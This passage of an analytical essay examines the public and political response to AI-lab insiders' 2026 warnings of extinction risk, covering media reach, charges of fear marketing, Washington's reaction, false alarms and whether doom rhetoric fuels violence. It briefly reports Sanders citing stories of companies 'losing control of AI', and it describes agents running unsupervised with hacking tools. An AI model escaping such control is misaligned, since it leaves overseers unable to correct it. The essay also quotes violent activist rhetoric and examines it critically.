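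People had heard much of this before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least four earlier resignations or joint warnings over safety since 2023. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about a million in two days for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

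Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar estimate when he left Google in 2023, but the public reaction was much smaller, so the size of the estimate can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered more. Most Americans had turned against new data centres in early 2026, and by September many were ready to hear bad news about the companies building them. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. On that account, 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more credible than Hinton.

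Who made the case probably mattered too. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and people tend to believe someone who speaks against their employer's interest. An outside campaigner who gives the same 10% estimate lacks that source of credibility.

The public may also have understood the number differently from the people who gave it. Axios explains that people at AI labs can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas outsiders take it as a safety warning. A figure of 10% sounds like a measurement, so it may be easier to believe than 99% even if both are guesses.

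On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards "the right path forward". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all this happened within nine hours.

The industry began moving toward a slowdown before the 10% warning, so the warning didn't convert it in less than a week. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition by the end of July for an international system that could slow AI development, and that Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Shortly before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,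 said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns, according to Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026). Amodei gave reasons other than the warning, including AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face in July. Coxon and Hubinger may have hastened a shift that the company heads had already begun.

None of the four asked for a pause either. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment research but would slow down only as far as America's lead over China allowed. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, permission for American companies to coordinate despite antitrust law, and talks with authoritarian governments. PauseAI could cite his fears, but he had not endorsed its demand.

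### Charges of fear marketing

Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people read Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate advertising. Even someone who isn't cynical can see how it could work as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful.

Coxon had anticipated this charge, writing in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told Axios that he left two months before he would have received any of his shares (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). That is good evidence that he wasn't trying to raise Anthropic's value for his own benefit. It doesn't rule out that motive for the people who stayed, though an employee who wanted to impress investors would hardly announce that the company has no plan for controlling its future products.

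Altman offered stronger evidence of his sincerity when he said OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026. But Nolan had reported three days earlier that OpenAI's listing was already slipping towards 2027, so the company may have given up little by delaying. OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

Other critics suspected the companies of wanting to write their own rules. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that failing to do so would show they had been after "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said, more mildly, that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the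 terms of their own safety measures.

Sacks's dare was a reasonable but inconclusive test of sincerity. A company can believe in the danger and still refuse to stop alone, for the reason Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause. Altman at least accepted part of the challenge, saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation to begin.

The near-certainty case is hard to mistake for advertising. A 10% risk leaves a 90% chance that investors get rich, but nobody would buy shares in a company whose product was almost sure to kill them. MIRI also has no AI model to sell, so its motives are less suspect than those of the people who gave the moderate estimate in September, who had money at stake.

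Some outsiders distrusted the AI companies but still took the danger seriously. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that people should believe them when they say their technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation based on advice from independent experts and the communities most affected.

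In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport went further and rejected the estimate itself. He doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, because he considered the models' abilities too uneven and limited. OpenAI's large collection of AI-produced mathematics appeared a month later, which makes those limits harder to rely on. Newport was still furious that employees would give such an estimate about their own product and keep working on it. He wanted the companies to stop developing agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks, and suggested that Congress might act.

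Newport's reaction shows that a warning can influence someone who doesn't believe it. He didn't need to accept Hubinger's 10% to think that a company whose staff believe it shouldn't be free to continue. This is close to the argument about consent, and only people inside the industry can prompt it. A sceptic can dismiss MIRI's warning that Anthropic might kill everyone, but when Anthropic's own staff give the same warning, the sceptic has to wonder why they still work there.

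### The response in Washington

Politicians in both parties took notice. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for "decisive action" to slow development and pointed out that the companies' heads had accepted the need for it.

Bernie Sanders had been alarmed for longer. On 10 August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that there was a new story "almost every day" about the companies losing control of AI (Sanders, 2026), and he announced his bill before Coxon resigned. In September he had a larger audience for the same position.

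*Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that wouldn't happen. He then told reporters that he wouldn't downplay the concerns, but that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Vice President JD Vance admitted he was concerned, but he found it "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging for regulation and said it felt like a Trojan horse. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes both men.

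Neither Trump nor Vance argued that 10% was too high. Trump mainly objected that America has to win the race, and Vance said he didn't trust the people asking for rules. A lower estimate wouldn't have answered either objection. Near-certain extinction would answer Trump's in principle, since the winner would die too, but he dismissed a 10% warning from inside the industry and is unlikely to accept a 95% estimate from MIRI.

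Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was still divided and had done nothing by the middle of the month. She thought major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident. The moderate warning had made extinction a respectable subject in Washington but had not led to a law.

### Warnings that don't come true

In 2024, a commenter on *AI pause can be the best course of action* imagined a huge campaign that fails to stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5. Nothing terrible happens after the release, and the same happens with GPT-6 and GPT-7. By the time a truly dangerous model arrives, the idea of a pause has become a "laughing stock". The commenter therefore wanted to hold off on demanding a pause until danger was imminent.

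Some people in AI safety think this has already begun. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, for fear that people would misuse it. One supporter of keeping PauseAI in reserve for a future disaster wrote that both this delay and the 2023 open letter had come to look like false alarms. PauseAI's own proposals included a ban on training models likely to score above 86% on a well-known multiple-choice test unless developers could guarantee their safety. A critic pointed out that many models had since passed that score and done no harm.

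Higher estimates of risk lose credibility faster when no disaster follows. Suppose a campaigner says each new model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a listener gives even odds to that claim and to new models being harmless. After three releases without a disaster, she should still give the campaigner a 42% chance of being right. If the campaigner had said 95%, she should give that claim only about a 5% chance after a single release without a disaster.

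Neither MIRI nor PauseAI claims that every new model will kill everyone, so the release of GPT-5 in 2025 didn't count against them. But a listener who has heard only "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may not know that "it" means superintelligence, and may think the prediction has failed each time a company releases a new model and no catastrophe follows.

A moderate estimate can also look like a false alarm. If the true risk of catastrophe is 10% over the next decade, there is a 90% chance that none will have happened by 2036, and people could then call Hubinger an alarmist. His estimate would have been right, just as a forecast of a 10% chance of rain can be right on a dry day, but most people judge warnings by what happens.

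Repeated warnings don't seem to have worn out the public's attention so far, since Coxon's reached far more people than the earlier ones. The July attack on Hugging Face helped, because it meant the danger he warned about wasn't wholly imaginary. Some journalists were still tired of such warnings. A reporter for Fortune (2026) greeted Coxon's post with "Another day, another doomsday AI post", and complained that such posts leave people anxious and unsure what to do.

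Campaigners can limit the damage from false alarms by saying what would count against their claims. The release of a harmless chatbot undermines the warning that "this release could be the end", but not the claim that "superintelligence built this way would probably kill us". Waiting until danger is imminent, as the commenter advised, would avoid false alarms altogether but leave governments very little time to act.

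### Whether talk of doom encourages violence

In November 2025, Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, assaulted a member who had refused him access to the group's money, and renounced nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and warned the police and the major AI companies that he might be dangerous. He disappeared on the morning of 21 November, when he was due in court for blocking OpenAI's doors, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Callers told the police he had threatened to murder people there. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026.

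The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* that talk of imminent doom creates conditions in which vulnerable people can become dangerous. A year earlier, she had publicly wondered whether the movement was creating "the next Unabomber". Her best evidence is the activists' own statements. Kirchner said on a podcast in 2024 that a criminal record doesn't matter if we will all be dead soon. His co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, wrote that if the world treated AGI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, many of them "would have a bullet put through their head".

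Kirchner's remark is direct evidence that expecting to die soon made him more willing to break the law, at least by blocking doors. It isn't evidence that this belief caused the assault, which Stop AI says was about money. Reichstadter's sentence is ugly, and many statements like it would make it hard for the movement to win people's trust. But Weiss-Blatt doesn't show that the sentence led anyone to attack a developer.

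In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry figures who blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer found that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even if the account is his, this doesn't show that the book made him do it, since a person who already wanted to attack an AI company would have good reason to read about AI. Lehane also has an interest in the accusation, because OpenAI backs political groups that use the word "doomers" for people who want to regulate it.

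To show that such warnings caused the attack, someone would need the attacker's account of his reasons, or evidence that people who read the warnings commit more violence than similar people who don't. Weiss-Blatt and Lehane provide neither. Many people have heard that AI could kill everyone, and hardly any have attacked anyone, so the effect can't be large for most listeners. The warnings could still affect a very few people enough for one of them to attack someone's home.

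The activists have firmly opposed violence in public. PauseAI and Stop AI don't allow even jokes about it. After Kirchner vanished, Stop AI said it wished no harm on anyone, "including the people developing artificial superintelligence". John Sherman, a podcaster who had interviewed Kirchner, begged him not to use violence, saying it "would fail miserably" and have terrible consequences for the movement. Sherman also took the interview down, which Weiss-Blatt could fairly see as a sign that he had second thoughts about broadcasting it.

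Sherman's practical point, that violence wouldn't work, is a better safeguard against it than a lower p(doom). A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths, so someone who thinks large enough stakes justify murder could justify it with a moderate estimate too. But injuring one executive wouldn't stop a company with thousands of employees, let alone its rivals, and it would discredit the people asking for a law that might. That holds whether the risk of extinction is 10% or 99%. The Stop AI members who reported Kirchner shared his fear of extinction, but they still warned the companies they were trying to shut down.
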